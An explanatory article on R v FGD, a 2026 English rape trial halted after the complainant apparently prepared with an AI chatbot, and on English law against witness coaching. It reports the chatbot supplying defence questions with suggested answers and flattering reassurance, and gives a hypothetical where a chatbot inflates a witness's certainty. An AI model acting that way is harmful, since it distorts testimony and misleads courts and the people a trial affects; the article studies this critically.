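# R v FGD: the English rape trial halted because the complainant had prepared with AI

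## What happened in the trial at Lewes Crown Court

R v FGD is an English rape case in which the complainant, the person who alleged the rape, apparently used an AI chatbot to prepare for questioning in court. Part-way through the trial at Lewes Crown Court, in south-east England, the judge learned of the preparation, decided that the defendant could no longer have a fair trial, and halted the case. The prosecution appealed. On 4 June 2026 the Court of Appeal in London treated the preparation as witness coaching, which English law forbids, but held that a fair trial was still possible and ordered a retrial. The appeal judges thought the case "unlikely to be an isolated example".

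The fullest account of the trial is in the appeal judgment, *R v FGD* (2026), which Lady Justice May gave on behalf of three judges. She left out every detail that might identify the case so that the court could publish the judgment before the retrial. In the case name, R stands for Rex, the King, in whose name prosecutions are brought, and FGD are random initials that hide the defendant's name. In the text, May calls the complainant C, with the pronoun "they", and the defendant R, for respondent, because the defendant was responding to the prosecution's appeal.

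### Who does what in a Crown Court rape trial

The Crown Court tries the most serious offences in England and Wales, normally with a judge and a jury of twelve. The judge decides questions of law, such as what evidence the jury may hear and whether the case can continue. The jury alone decides whether the defendant is guilty, and may convict only if it is sure. The judge at Lewes was a Recorder, a part-time judge.

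The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) brings the case, one barrister presents it to the jury, and another represents the defendant. The complainant has no barrister in the trial because they are legally a prosecution witness and not a party, even where the whole case rests on what they say. To prove rape, the prosecution has to show that the defendant intentionally penetrated the complainant, that the complainant did not consent, and that the defendant did not reasonably believe the complainant consented.

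The prosecution goes first. Each of its witnesses gives their account (evidence-in-chief), which the defence barrister then tests in cross-examination. After the prosecution's evidence, the defence can ask the judge to stop the case because there is too little for a jury to convict on (a half-time submission). If the judge refuses, the defendant may give evidence and call witnesses. Closing speeches and the judge's legal directions come before the verdict. In sexual cases, the directions include a standard warning against stereotypes. The Secret Barrister (2026), a barrister who writes under that pen name, quotes part of it in *How can Russell Brand’s barrister suggest that a victim of sexual assault*: "there is no typical rape, typical rapist or typical person that is raped".

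The Lewes trial stopped while the prosecution was still presenting its case, after the jury had heard from one witness.

In a rape trial, the complainant's evidence-in-chief is usually a video recording. Soon after the complaint, a police officer films an interview with the complainant under official guidance on "Achieving Best Evidence" (an ABE interview). The Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 allows the prosecution to play this recording to the jury at trial, when it may be years old, in place of live questions from its own barrister. The complainant then answers the defence barrister's questions, often from behind a screen or over a video link.

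The gap can be long because cases are slow to reach a jury. In another rape prosecution, which May also considered on appeal, the defendant pleaded not guilty at Norwich on 27 September 2024 and the trial began almost eighteen months later, on 23 March 2026. According to the information the appeal judges had, C's interview took place shortly after C first complained to the police, some years before the trial and long before C turned to AI. This order of events mattered a good deal in the appeal.

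### The allegation, the screenshots and the phone

C and R knew each other and had had casual, consensual sex, which C had ended some weeks before the night in question. The prosecution alleged that R had sex with C that night when C was under the influence of alcohol and drugs. It alleged that C would not have consented and was in any event incapable of consenting, which would have been obvious to R. R's defence was that no penetration took place or, if it did, that C consented.

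C was the only prosecution witness. May also mentions text messages to friends from the time, but the verdict was going to depend largely on whether the jury believed C.

During cross-examination, the defence barrister challenged C about where C had been at a particular time that evening. After court, C went home, apparently looked through their cloud storage, and produced screenshots to show where they had been and when. The next day, the prosecution asked the Recorder for permission to recall C as a witness so that the jury could see the new material. May does not record whether the jury saw it.

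The defence responded by asking for a full download of C's phone. Under the disclosure rules, the prosecution must give the defence material that might help it or weaken the prosecution case, and there seem to have been earlier problems in this case over material from the phone. When a witness selects screenshots overnight, it is also natural to ask what else is on the phone. The Recorder ordered the download and adjourned the trial for some days. Neither side challenged that order on appeal, so May's court had no transcript of the Recorder's reasons, though the judges were uneasy about how broad the order was.

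C's attempt to answer a single question about their whereabouts led to the discovery that C had used AI. Nothing in the judgment suggests that anyone had suspected it before the download, or that the screenshots themselves were connected to it.

### The AI documents

The download revealed two documents, which May calls "the AI documents". They contained a summary of what C remembered of the night, followed by a mock cross-examination of C on that account, with suggested answers.

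They have an introduction, addressed to C in the manner of a counsellor or a friend. It starts with a wish to "check in with you again", followed by a warning that the night in question is "the heart of the case" and hard to go through in such detail, and a request that C have someone with them, or available, that day. It then sets out the plan, which is to pull together everything C has "shared about that night into one clear picture", so that C can see "how strong and consistent your account actually is", and then to go through "every question a defence lawyer might ask with suggested answers".

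Several pages follow, with the promised summary and 24 questions and suggested answers. May describes the questions as "highly pertinent" and names four of the headings that group them:

- "On what happened that night"
- "On Consent and Capacity"
- "On Physical Evidence"
- "On Your Behaviour After"

She gives these as examples, so there may have been others. Consent and capacity were central to the prosecution case, and the physical evidence presumably bore on R's denial of any penetration. The questions' writer, whether a person or an AI, therefore had a fair idea of what the trial would be about.

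In the introduction, "again" implies at least one earlier exchange of the same kind, and "this section" implies that other sections dealt with other parts of the case. May does not say whether the download produced any of that other material. The reassurance comes first, so C would have read that their account was strong and consistent before reaching the first question.

Someone then asked C who they had been communicating with. C replied, "I had put stuff into AI to help me prepare myself for the court".

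That sentence is almost all the published evidence about where the documents came from. C's prompts are unknown, as May states. The published extracts don't show whether C asked for suggested answers, or asked only for help preparing and was given the answers anyway.

The defence also did not accept that AI wrote the documents, and left open the possibility that they came from a real person who had been in touch with C. The Recorder did not settle the matter, but he was satisfied that there had been coaching, "whether or not done by AI or someone else". The Court of Appeal worked on the assumption that AI had generated the documents in response to C's prompts. That assumption is plausible, since C's own explanation supports it and the introduction sounds like a chatbot, but no court has decided whether it is true.

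May does not name the chatbot or give the date C used it. The form of the documents is also unclear. In the ruling that halted the trial, the Recorder referred to "the contents of that email in combination with the notes", a phrase that May quotes without explaining. An email might have given the defence a reason to suspect a human correspondent, but people also email things to themselves. The judgment reproduces none of the 24 questions or the suggested answers, so an outsider cannot compare them with C's police interview or with what C said in cross-examination. Nobody has established whether C used any of the suggested answers in the witness box.

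### How the trial ended, and when

After receiving the documents, the defence barrister applied for a stay for abuse of process, an order that halts a prosecution, arguing that a fair trial had become impossible. The Recorder heard argument, considered it overnight and granted the stay. The prosecution gave notice of appeal under section 58 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, which lets prosecutors challenge certain rulings that would otherwise end a case. To use it, the prosecution has to accept that the defendant will be acquitted if the appeal fails. The Recorder then discharged the jury, which meant those jurors would not give a verdict even if the appeal succeeded.

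No published source gives the dates of the trial, but the Recorder probably stopped it between January and the end of May 2026. The appeal's case number begins with 2026, prosecutors have to give notice of this kind of appeal almost as soon as the judge has ruled, and the appeal judgment is dated 4 June 2026.

The press began covering the case more than seven weeks later. The earliest dated account is Peters & Peters' *Don’t prompt the witness* (2026), a law firm's note of 26 July. National newspapers picked the story up over the next two days, and by 28 July it had reached readers in Canada, Greece and the United States. Jacqueline So (2026), in *UK trial halts over witness’ AI use*, wrote on 28 July that the trial had "recently" halted, which is loose at best because it had stopped well before late July. In August, QLS Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026) advised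 Australian lawyers, among other things, to tell witnesses not to ask a chatbot what to say.

### Where press accounts depart from the judgment

The Law Society Gazette's report stays close to Lady Justice May's words, and So relied on it when writing for Canadian readers. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses’ use of AI* (2026) is also a sound summary, except that one paragraph misnames May as "King LJ". Other accounts are less reliable, and some of their errors affect how C comes across.

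The most serious unconfirmed claim appears in Katsaros's *Βρετανία* (2026), an article for the Greek edition of HuffPost that relied on the Daily Mail. It reported that C had asked the chatbot for advice on how to present their version of the night. This would be damaging if true, but the prompts are unknown. Katsaros also called R a former partner, and *UK rape trial collapses after accuser admits using AI chatbot* (2026), from the American conservative outlet Human Events, said the two were in a "consensual relationship". May refers only to casual sex between people who knew each other.

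Several reports make firmer claims about the technology than the court did. Eastern Eye's *How a UK rape trial sparked a warning over AI-generated testimony* refers to "chat logs", whereas May describes two documents. It also presents the judges as warning against ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, none of which the judgment mentions. Slaughter and May wrote in *AI as witness coach* that "it was found" that C had fed material into an AI tool, but the court only assumed this for the purposes of the appeal.

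Peters & Peters also gets the order of events wrong. It places the screenshots in the middle of the cross-examination, as though C had produced them in the witness box, but C brought them to court the next day. Simmons & Simmons' *Court warns of witness coaching by AI* (2026) describes the screenshots as showing where "she and the defendant had been". This looks like a misreading of the court's neutral pronoun. May wrote that C wanted to show where "they" had been, meaning C alone.

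Human Events and Eastern Eye both mistook a quotation for the appeal judges' own comment on AI. The passage, which says that an honest witness may shift the emphasis of their evidence and a dishonest one may improve it, was May's quotation from R v Momodou and Limani, a 2005 decision about people training other people. May also described C's evidence-in-chief as "uncontaminated", which was part of her reason for overturning the Recorder's decision, but So attributed the word to the Recorder and applied it to C's evidence as a whole.

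### The retrial

May directed that the case go before the Resident Judge, the senior judge at the Crown Court concerned, within two weeks (by 18 June 2026). The retrial was to take place as soon as possible because the allegations were already "of some age". R remained on unconditional bail.

As of early December 2026, no published report gives a date for the retrial or a verdict. This is only weak evidence that the retrial has not happened, because the judgment does not include R's name or anything else that would identify the case, and complainants in rape cases have lifelong anonymity in English law. A local newspaper could cover the whole retrial without its readers connecting it with R v FGD.

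## The English rule against coaching witnesses

On appeal, the prosecution did not dispute that the AI documents amounted to some form of forbidden coaching. The Recorder and the appeal judges both took the rule from R v Momodou and Limani, a 2005 Court of Appeal decision. Under that rule, a witness may learn how a court works and what giving evidence is like (familiarisation), but nobody may train them on the evidence they will give (coaching, or witness training). The two can look alike, since a practice cross-examination may be either.

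### The officers at Yarl's Wood

The 2005 case arose from a disturbance on 14 February 2002 at Yarl's Wood, an immigration detention centre in Bedfordshire that had opened three months earlier. According to the Court of Appeal's *R v Momodou (Henry); R v Limani (Beher)* (2005), it started that evening when staff of Group 4, the private company that ran the centre, restrained a female detainee. Male detainees saw this through the window of a locked door and smashed the glass. The trouble spread, detainees took control of the centre for several hours, and fire destroyed half the building. After a trial of almost four months at Harrow Crown Court, a jury convicted Henry Momodou and Beher Limani of violent disorder in August 2003. Each received four years in prison.

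The prosecution relied largely on the Group 4 officers who had been on duty, and their accounts did not always match. One officer saw Momodou punch the window with his fist. Another believed Momodou had broken it with a piece of metal, a third thought it had been broken with a chair leg, and a fourth blamed a different defendant.

Before the trial, Group 4's solicitors had arranged training for some of these officers. The most detailed description is Athwal's *Yarl’s Wood trial*, an Institute of Race Relations comment piece sympathetic to the defendants. A training company, Bond Solon, taught the officers "courtroom skills" using an invented case about a "Butlins Detention Centre" for asylum seekers (Butlin's is a chain of British holiday camps). Nobody kept a record of what the trainers and officers said. The training did not reliably produce polished witnesses. One officer had at least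 six hours of it, and the prosecution's own barrister then described that officer in court as the "worst witness ever seen".

May confirms that both sides at the Harrow trial accepted, as an agreed fact for the jury, that the training had been "wholly inappropriate and improper". A summary on the legal reference site Swarb, *Regina v Momodou and Limani*, adds that the officers had received counselling about the after-effects of the disturbance, and that the appeal judges discussed the dangers of both therapy and practising evidence.

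Momodou and Limani argued on appeal that the training had made their convictions unsafe. They lost, essentially because the jury had known about the training. But the court also set out what lawyers could and could not do with witnesses, and English courts have relied on that statement since.

### Why the court banned training outright

The reasoning is in paragraph 61 of the judgment, which May quoted at length in R v FGD. Lord Justice Judge began by saying that witnesses should give their own evidence, as unaffected as practicable by what anyone else has said, whether in a formal session or in casual conversation.

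He then considered the mildest kind of training, one-to-one with a trainer who has no connection with the facts. Even there, he thought, the witness may come to sense, even unconsciously, that part of their account does not fit what others are saying, or is "not quite what is required of him". He did not explain how a trainer who knows nothing of the case could convey this, but it is easy to imagine a witness learning that an answer sounds weak because the trainer keeps going back to it.

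An honest witness may respond to coaching by shifting the emphasis of their evidence towards what now seems a more accurate or better remembered version, without saying anything they believe to be false. An officer who was fairly sure that he saw a particular man at the window might drop the word "fairly" and think he was only being clearer. A dishonest witness gains more, because practice questions show where a false story needs work. Judge said such a witness will "very rapidly calculate" how to improve it.

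Training several witnesses together is worse, because each hears the others. Their memories may change, and they may bring their accounts into line, by agreement or without noticing. For example, the officers at Yarl's Wood were in different places when they saw the window break, and they remembered different things. A jury could learn something from their disagreement. If the officers had first discussed what they saw in a training session, the jury might have heard one version several times and mistaken the repetition for corroboration.

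Judge LJ accepted that none of this was inevitable, but he prohibited training because the risk is constant and because the rule also protects witnesses from unfounded suspicion that they have tailored their evidence. A court can therefore find that coaching took place without finding that it changed any answers, as the Recorder did at Lewes. The passage cites earlier cases but no psychological research, so it rests on the judges' own view of how witnesses behave.

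The court called its ban on training the "logical consequence" of a well-known principle that witnesses should not discuss their evidence together or see each other's statements, and cited four decisions from 1971 to 2002. Those cases concerned witnesses talking to each other. In *Regina v Arif* (1993), for instance, the court said that potential witnesses should be discouraged from discussing their evidence before trial, which is milder than a prohibition.

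The principle, which applies "so far as practicable", has also had a large exception for police officers. In *Regina v Skinner*, another decision of 1993, Lord Justice Farquharson said that officers could confer while writing up their notebooks just after an event they had both taken part in. Courts had tolerated this since the time of Lord Goddard, who was Lord Chief Justice until 1958. In 2008 the family of a man shot by police challenged a similar practice. The court rejected the challenge, partly because officers might refuse to cooperate if they could not confer, but the judge acknowledged a very real risk that the officers' accounts would contaminate one another, as the Law Gazette reported.

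Banning one-to-one training required a step beyond this principle. Witnesses who talk to each other can pass on facts, but a trainer who knows nothing of the case has no other account of events to pass on. Judge LJ answered that the session itself can teach a witness what is wanted. That is plausible, but it is a different danger from the one in the older cases, so the word "logical" overstates how closely the ban follows from the principle.

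### Familiarisation, and where it stops

In the next paragraph of the judgment, the court welcomed familiarisation. Witnesses should not be disadvantaged by ignorance of the process or surprised by how it works. They may learn the layout of the court, the likely order of events and each person's responsibilities. Familiarisation may improve how they give evidence, for example by calming their nerves, as long as the evidence remains their own.

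In May 2004, less than a year before it condemned the Yarl's Wood sessions, the Court of Appeal praised a ruling that had approved a witness training course. The ruling came in *Regina v Salisbury*, a case at Chester Crown Court in which a barrister had taught witnesses about the pitfalls of giving evidence. She forbade collusion and used nothing that resembled the facts of the case. Mr Justice Pitchford called the course an exercise "any witness would be entitled to enjoy". *The Well-educated Witness* (Soanes, 2014), an article by a lawyer who has trained witnesses himself, says that under Pitchford's test, proper training must be incapable of turning a lying but incompetent witness into a lying but impressive one. The Yarl's Wood officers had also taken an outside trainer's course, but they had practised on a thinly disguised version of their own case.

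Momodou therefore set conditions for any course run by an outside agency, and The Independent's *Friday Law Report* (2005) set them out shortly after the judgment. A solicitor or barrister should normally supervise the course. Nobody involved should have personal knowledge of the matters in dispute. The materials must bear no similarity "whatever" to the issues in the case and must not trigger the witness's memory of events. If anyone starts discussing the case, the trainer must stop them, explain why, and record the warning. The organisers must keep all the materials and a list of who attended.

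The CPS should also be told in advance about any course for prosecution witnesses, and defence lawyers have a professional duty to tell the judge about any course for theirs. The barrister Coltart (2025) objects to the duty on the defence, arguing that nothing in statute or the procedure rules requires such disclosure and that it exposes a defendant to cross-examination about the training in front of the jury, even if the training was lawful. He suggests asking the judge before trial to rule that a course that followed the guidance is irrelevant and that nobody should mention it. He concedes, however, that an advocate would be brave, perhaps foolish, to ignore the Court of Appeal.

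There is some evidence that familiarisation helps witnesses to be accurate as well as calm. Soanes describes a 2012 experiment by Wheatcroft and Ellison in which sixty adults watched a mock crime and were then cross-examined by a barrister, who used either complicated questions or simpler versions of them. The half who had read written guidance on cross-examination beforehand gave more correct answers and made fewer errors than the rest. This supports the general preparation that the law allows, but it provides little evidence about rehearsing particular answers, and the participants had no stake in a verdict.

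Soanes also points out that the full version of this training, with practice cross-examination by an independent lawyer, is expensive, so it goes mostly to witnesses in high-value civil cases, who are often used to pressure and public speaking. A complainant in a rape trial is unlikely to receive it.

Two documents explain in more detail what is and isn't allowed in practice. *Witness Preparation* (2005) is a note for barristers from their professional body, the Bar Council, which last reviewed it in November 2025. *Speaking to Witnesses at Court* is the CPS's guidance for prosecutors. The pairs below come from these documents and from Momodou itself.

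| Allowed | Not allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a witness the courtroom and explaining the order of questioning | Discussing the evidence the witness intends to give | Momodou |
| Encouraging a witness to reread their own statement | Showing them another witness's statement in a criminal case | CPS; Momodou |
| Telling a witness to say so if they cannot remember | Suggesting what they should say on a disputed point | CPS; Bar Council |
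| Telling a witness that the defence is consent | Discussing the facts behind that defence | CPS |
| Holding a mock cross-examination about an unrelated, invented event | Holding one on facts similar to those of the case | Bar Council |
| Mentioning, in very general terms, an incident that may come up (probably allowed) | Giving the witness suggested questions | Bar Council |

The Bar Council tells barristers to refuse to take part in a mock cross-examination, even one based on invented facts, if there is any risk that it would give a witness's evidence a "specious quality". This means making the evidence sound convincing whether or not it is right.

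### What prosecutors may tell a complainant

According to Soanes, until well into the twentieth century witnesses normally first met the barrister calling them when they entered the witness box. Current CPS guidance, updated in October 2024, says that the prosecutor conducting the case should meet every witness before they give evidence. The Witness Service, run by the charity Citizens Advice, also arranges pre-trial visits to the courtroom for both prosecution and defence witnesses.

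Much of what the prosecutor explains is practical. The defence barrister's job is to put the defendant's case, which may mean suggesting that the witness is mistaken or lying. The witness should listen to each suggestion and say clearly whether they agree. The witness can ask for a break, or ask the barrister to rephrase a question. Being unable to remember something is not a sign of weakness. Giving evidence isn't a "memory game", so the prosecutor should encourage witnesses to go over their statement or recorded interview beforehand. For a complainant such as C, this means watching the ABE interview.

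English courts have long allowed witnesses to reread their own statements before giving evidence. In the 1971 case *R v Richardson (David)*, reported by ICLR, prosecution witnesses read their police statements outside the courtroom before a trial held eighteen months after the alleged offences. Courts accept the practice because memories fade and a statement made near the time contains only the witness's own account.

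On cross-examination, the guidance lets prosecutors give a witness three pieces of information about their own case:

- the general nature of the defence, such as consent or mistaken identity
- the fact that the defence has received records about the witness from a third party, such as medical or counselling notes
- the fact that the judge has allowed questions about the witness's bad character or sexual history

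In each case the prosecutor may not go on to say how the defence might use the records, discuss or guess at the specific questions, or talk about how to answer them. Someone takes a note of the conversation, and the usual disclosure duty covers whatever the witness says in it.

The guidance seems partly aimed at prosecutors who had been telling witnesses too little. It says that leaving vulnerable witnesses to "work it out for themselves" is unfair and unrealistic, and that calling this basic information coaching is "unhelpful and inaccurate".

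Adults who report rape or another serious sexual offence can have this conversation earlier, and at more length. Jacques reported in *New measures unveiled to improve service to victims of sexual crime* (December 2024) that the CPS was now offering all of them a meeting before trial. Under the CPS's *pre-trial meetings for adult victims of rape and other serious sexual offences*, the CPS should send the offer within 14 days of the court listing the case for trial. If the complainant does not reply, the CPS asks again at least three months before the trial date. Two CPS staff attend, one to take notes, and the complainant can bring a supporter. The trial barrister may or may not attend.

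The meeting covers the stages of the case, the purpose of cross-examination, screens and video links, therapy, and the complainant's right to anonymity, but it cannot cover the evidence. A complainant who wants to add to or correct their account has to speak to the police separately. The limits on discussing questions and answers are the same as at court. CPS staff must also avoid appearing to have influenced what the complainant will say, which follows the concern in Momodou about unfounded suspicion.

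The CPS acknowledges in the same guide that complainants have told it they wish they had been better prepared for what court is really like. These meetings should help, and a complainant who accepts everything on offer will know that the defence is consent and that the questions may be very personal. But they won't know what the questions are, and nobody official will have practised the answers with them, which is the preparation many people would most want. The AI documents on C's phone supplied both the questions and practice in answering them. May does not record what meetings or other help C had before the trial, so it is unclear whether C turned to AI after official preparation or in place of it.

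### The Bar's conduct rule, and civil cases

As well as following Momodou, barristers must obey rule C9.4 in the handbook of their regulator, the Bar Standards Board, which forbids them to "rehearse, practise with or coach a witness in respect of their evidence". The handbook treats this as part of the duty to act with honesty and integrity. Other rules forbid barristers to encourage misleading evidence, or to draft a statement containing facts that they do not reasonably believe the witness would give in person. Trying to persuade a witness to change their evidence can also be contempt of court, although urging them to tell the truth may not be.

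The Bar Council's note sets out the Council's interpretation of these rules. The note does not bind the regulator or a disciplinary tribunal, but a barrister who departed from it would have to justify doing so. One passage describes a situation close to the facts at Lewes. An anxious witness in a civil or family case may well ask what the other side will ask them, and the Bar Council says that priming the witness with suggested questions "would clearly infringe" rule C9.4. On that reading, a barrister who gave C the 24 questions without any suggested answers would have broken the rule.

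Rule C9.4 applies only to barristers. The prohibition in Momodou is wider. It covers training for criminal trials generally, and the case was about a commercial training company.

According to the Bar Council, no binding decision settles how far Momodou applies outside criminal cases, although many lawyers' summaries suggest more certainty. Simmons & Simmons state without qualification that English law forbids coaching in both civil and criminal proceedings, and May wrote that witness training is "forbidden in all jurisdictions". She presumably meant the criminal, civil and family courts of England and Wales, since the statement is untrue of the United States. The Bar Council advises barristers that it would be "prudent" to assume that the general principles apply in civil and family courts, and in arbitration wherever it takes place. Rule C9.4 applies to barristers in all of these anyway,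 so the uncertainty matters more for other people who prepare witnesses.

The older ban on sharing evidence could hardly apply in full to civil cases, where witnesses normally give their evidence-in-chief in a written statement that lawyers commonly help to draft. The two sides exchange statements before the trial, so a witness may well read and respond to what others have said. The rules require the statement to be in the witness's own words where practicable. A lawyer may discuss weaknesses in the evidence and ask about topics likely to come up, but must not rehearse the questions or supply answers.

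Because civil witnesses give so much of their evidence in this prepared form, the court hears their independent memory in cross-examination. Soanes draws this point from Ultraframe v Fielding, a High Court case decided a few months after Momodou. The judge in Ultraframe required an account of the training that witnesses had received, and accepted mock cross-examination as a method, but thought it highly undesirable for witnesses to write their own case study or choose the topics.

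Lawful training can also backfire. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) describes a judge who noticed that a witness others had called "very talkative and effusive" did not come across that way in court. The judge remarked that this witness had received between four and four and a half hours of training, while another witness, who had received none, was "impressive". The firm took this to mean that the training had cast doubt on the first witness's credibility, though nerves could also explain the change in manner.

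### The American alternative

American lawyers do much of what rule C9.4 forbids. The article *within boundaries*, in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, describes mock courtrooms in the United States where lawyers cross-examine witnesses on the evidence they will give at trial. Soanes puts the United States at the permissive end of the common-law world and England and Wales at the cautious end. According to the Bar Council, the regulator of English barristers has said informally that it would not ordinarily enforce the English standard against a barrister who is also a New York attorney and is working in that role, where coaching is permitted and "perhaps expected". This does not apply if the witness may also give evidence in related proceedings in England or Wales.

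The American system is also adversarial, yet it allows witnesses to rehearse, which would be odd if rehearsal corrupted evidence as badly as the court in Momodou suggested. It relies on cross-examination to deal with the problem. The opposing lawyer can ask how often a witness rehearsed and with whom, test whether the answers hold up away from the script, and invite the jury to discount anything that sounds learned. Rehearsal also gives witnesses practice before they face a professional questioner.

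Soanes supports the English rule, but his article contains material for a second argument against it. By the time a witness reaches court, police officers have interviewed them, lawyers may have put their story in order, and friends and relatives have asked what happened. He compares this with the forensic principle that two objects that touch leave traces on each other. If other people's questions have already influenced every account, a ban on coaching removes only one of several influences.

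English judges do not claim that a witness can be wholly free of influence, which is why Momodou includes the qualification "so far as practicable". They are mainly concerned with the limits of what cross-examination can find, because coaching usually happens in private. May observed that part of the ordinary danger is training "behind closed doors" without a full record, so that nobody can discover exactly what the trainer said or suggested. The Yarl's Wood sessions were held in private without such a record.

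A full record would not address Judge's other concern, that an honest witness's evidence may change without the witness noticing. Cross-examination is good at catching people who know they are hiding something. But this witness sincerely believes the altered version and so has nothing to hide. If asked whether the practice changed their evidence, they will truthfully say they don't think so.

In R v Sarwar, a 2013 appeal that Soanes discusses, police had interviewed an informer 48 times. At the request of the prosecution's barrister, they then interviewed him again to clear up inconsistencies, and warned him that these might lead to attacks on his credibility. The Court of Appeal said that this was improper, though not "frank witness coaching", because nobody had advised him how to answer questions or put him through a practice cross-examination. The harm was that the jury could no longer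 see him face the difficult questions "freshly". The court still upheld the convictions.

The reply about the honest witness seems the hardest of these to answer, and it applies most strongly when a case depends on one person's memory, as at Lewes. The argument from secrecy is weaker in the Lewes case because the AI documents preserved the suggested answers in writing. Neither May nor Soanes cites any research comparing how often juries reach the wrong verdict under the two systems, so the English preference for an unrehearsed witness remains a judgment about risk.

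## When preparing with a chatbot counts as coaching

C's only published reason for using AI is that they wanted help preparing for court. This is understandable given the circumstances of rape complainants in England and Wales.

### The wait for trial, and the help on offer

In 2025 rape cases took an average of 424 days to complete after reaching the Crown Court, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Specialist rape courts rolled out across the country* (2026). That figure excludes the police investigation. According to *Breaking Point*, a campaign page from the charity Rape Crisis, 4,657 adult rape cases were awaiting trial at the end of 2025, 126% more than three years earlier. Another 1,104 arrived between April and June 2026. That is the highest quarterly number in the Ministry of Justice's *Access to justice* (2026), whose figures go back to 2016, and about six times the number for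 the same months of 2018.

A complainant may also have to brace for trial more than once, months apart, because trial dates can change. Courts had to reschedule 26% of the Crown Court trials due to start in the last three months of 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026). In the Victims' Commissioner's *Victim Survey 2026* (2026), which drew on the experiences of more than 6,000 victims of rape and other crimes, 47% of those whose case went to the Crown Court had a postponement.

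Only 24% of the victims in that survey said they had been referred to a support service or had found one themselves. One victim of rape and sexual assault heard at 5.15pm on a Friday that her trial would start on the Monday, and she met the prosecution barrister two minutes before she gave evidence. She does not say when this happened, so it may have been before the CPS began offering every adult rape complainant a meeting.

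In September 2026 the government promised fixed dates for rape trials, a specially equipped courtroom in every Crown Court within two years, and a pilot scheme giving victims of sex offences a single point of contact. Ciara Bergman, who runs Rape Crisis England & Wales, called the package a significant step forward. Neither her comments nor the Victims' Commissioner's announcement mentions AI, so they don't show how many complainants prepare with it.

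These reforms should make the wait shorter and less lonely, but they leave the rule against coaching unchanged. A complainant with a fixed date and a named contact would still have no professional to ask what the defence barrister is likely to put to them and how they might answer. A chatbot will respond to both questions for free, at any hour and as often as the complainant likes. A friend might help too, but the complainant would have to tell them what happened.

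### A point that nobody argued on appeal

At Lewes, the Recorder worked through the questions with the prosecution barrister, then concluded that the AI documents amounted to coaching, regardless of who had written them. The barrister said he respected that decision. On appeal, a new and more senior prosecution barrister, Paul Jarvis KC, challenged the decision to halt the trial, but May recorded that he did not dispute that the documents were some form of forbidden coaching.

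This was a sensible way to run the appeal. Jarvis could win by showing that a jury could deal with coaching, without having to defend what C had done. The defence wanted the documents to count as coaching, since its whole application depended on that. C might have wanted to argue the opposite, but had no barrister to do it. So the Court of Appeal never heard the argument that C had done nothing forbidden.

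That affects how far the ruling binds other judges. English courts must follow the legal reasoning on which a higher court's decision depends. Its other remarks may persuade them but do not bind them. A proposition also generally does not bind later courts if the higher court assumed it because both sides agreed.

The appeal judges did not need to decide that the documents were coaching. They allowed the appeal because R could have a fair trial despite the documents, and the reasons for halting the trial would have been even weaker if the documents had been harmless. A prosecutor in a later case could therefore accept everything the court decided in R v FGD and still argue that a witness's chatbot notes were not coaching.

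Some law firms' summaries overstate what the court decided. Slaughter and May report that the court found that a witness who prepares with AI has been impermissibly coached. Dechert reports more accurately that the court "did not disturb" the Recorder's description, which neither side had argued against.

In practice the difference may be small. May wrote that coaching "by any means" is not permitted, and a Crown Court judge is unlikely to ignore such a recent and direct statement from the Court of Appeal. The documents at Lewes were also an easy case because they contained suggested answers to questions about the events in dispute. The concession is more likely to matter when a witness has done something milder.

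### Whether coaching needs a coach

The court did not hear the opposing argument, which would have been roughly that a witness who uses a chatbot is still preparing alone, with a better notebook. In Momodou, Judge LJ wanted witnesses to be uninfluenced by what "anyone else" has said, and on this view a chatbot is not a person. All witnesses think about cross-examination beforehand, and no rule stops them from imagining the worst question, or from writing out a list of questions and working out an honest answer to each. All the information a chatbot has about the events came from the witness.

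Unlike a notebook, a chatbot can add things its user never wrote. Suppose a witness, Sam, was robbed outside a railway station at night. She told the police that there was a street light nearby and that she saw the robber's face "for a moment". The defence is mistaken identity. Sam types her account into a chatbot and asks how to answer if the barrister says she cannot be sure it was him. It replies, "I saw his face clearly under the street light, and I am certain."

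The chatbot added the word "clearly" and the certainty to Sam's own details about the light and the face, and those additions are what the jury has to judge. If Sam gives that answer in court, she may believe all of it, and the jury couldn't tell that two of the ideas came from software.

Judge LJ's warning about a trainer with no connection to the facts fits this example well. A chatbot has no other account of the robbery to pass on, but it can produce the questions a barrister would ask, and answers that sound better than the witness's own. C's documents also included an assessment that C's account was "strong and consistent", which a notebook could not have provided. Peters & Peters similarly warn lawyers not to assume that AI is "a harmless private rehearsal space".

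Preparing with a chatbot should count as coaching only if the chatbot supplies material from outside the witness's memory that bears on her own evidence, as the answer written for Sam does. An explanation of who sits where in court also comes from outside her memory, but the court in Momodou welcomed that kind of help. With that limit, the reply to the "no coach" argument is convincing. A friend who wrote Sam the same answer would be coaching her, and it is hard to see why the answer is safer when software writes it.

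The High Court took a similarly practical view of technology in March 2026, in the civil case UAB v Oneta. Bristows' *Witness Coaching 2.0* (2026) describes how a witness was coached through smart glasses connected to his phone while the other side's barrister was questioning him. The judge rejected all of his evidence, including his written statement. C's case is milder, because the help apparently came before the questioning rather than during it.

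Calling C's preparation coaching does not mean that C committed an offence. The Recorder mentioned that coaching could amount to an attempt to pervert the course of justice, but that crime requires an intention to pervert it, which an anxious witness trying to get ready would not normally have. May did not suggest that C had committed any offence. When a witness prepares alone, the main legal consequence is that the judge may exclude their evidence or the jury may distrust it.

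### Where particular prompts fall

The court in R v FGD did not know what C had typed, so it did not rule directly on any prompt. The table applies the reasoning in Momodou and the professional guidance to nine prompts that Sam might try, from the most general to the most specific.

| Sam's prompt | Which side of the line | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| "What happens in cross-examination?" | Familiarisation | Almost certain |
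| "Cross-examine me about an invented car accident" | Familiarisation, if nothing resembles the robbery | Fairly sure |
| "What do barristers usually ask in mistaken identity cases?" | Probably familiarisation | Unsure |
| "Summarise my police statement" | Could be either | Very unsure |
| "Make my account clearer" | Probably coaching | Fairly sure |
| "Which parts of my account look weak?" | Coaching | Sure |
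| "Here is my account. What will his barrister ask me?" | Coaching | Fairly sure |
| "Ask me those questions and let me practise" | Coaching | Sure |
| "Write answers to these questions" | Coaching | Almost certain |

The first prompt is a request for information that a court leaflet or the Witness Service would give. The most likely problem is a wrong answer, such as one that describes American practice and encourages Sam to rehearse.

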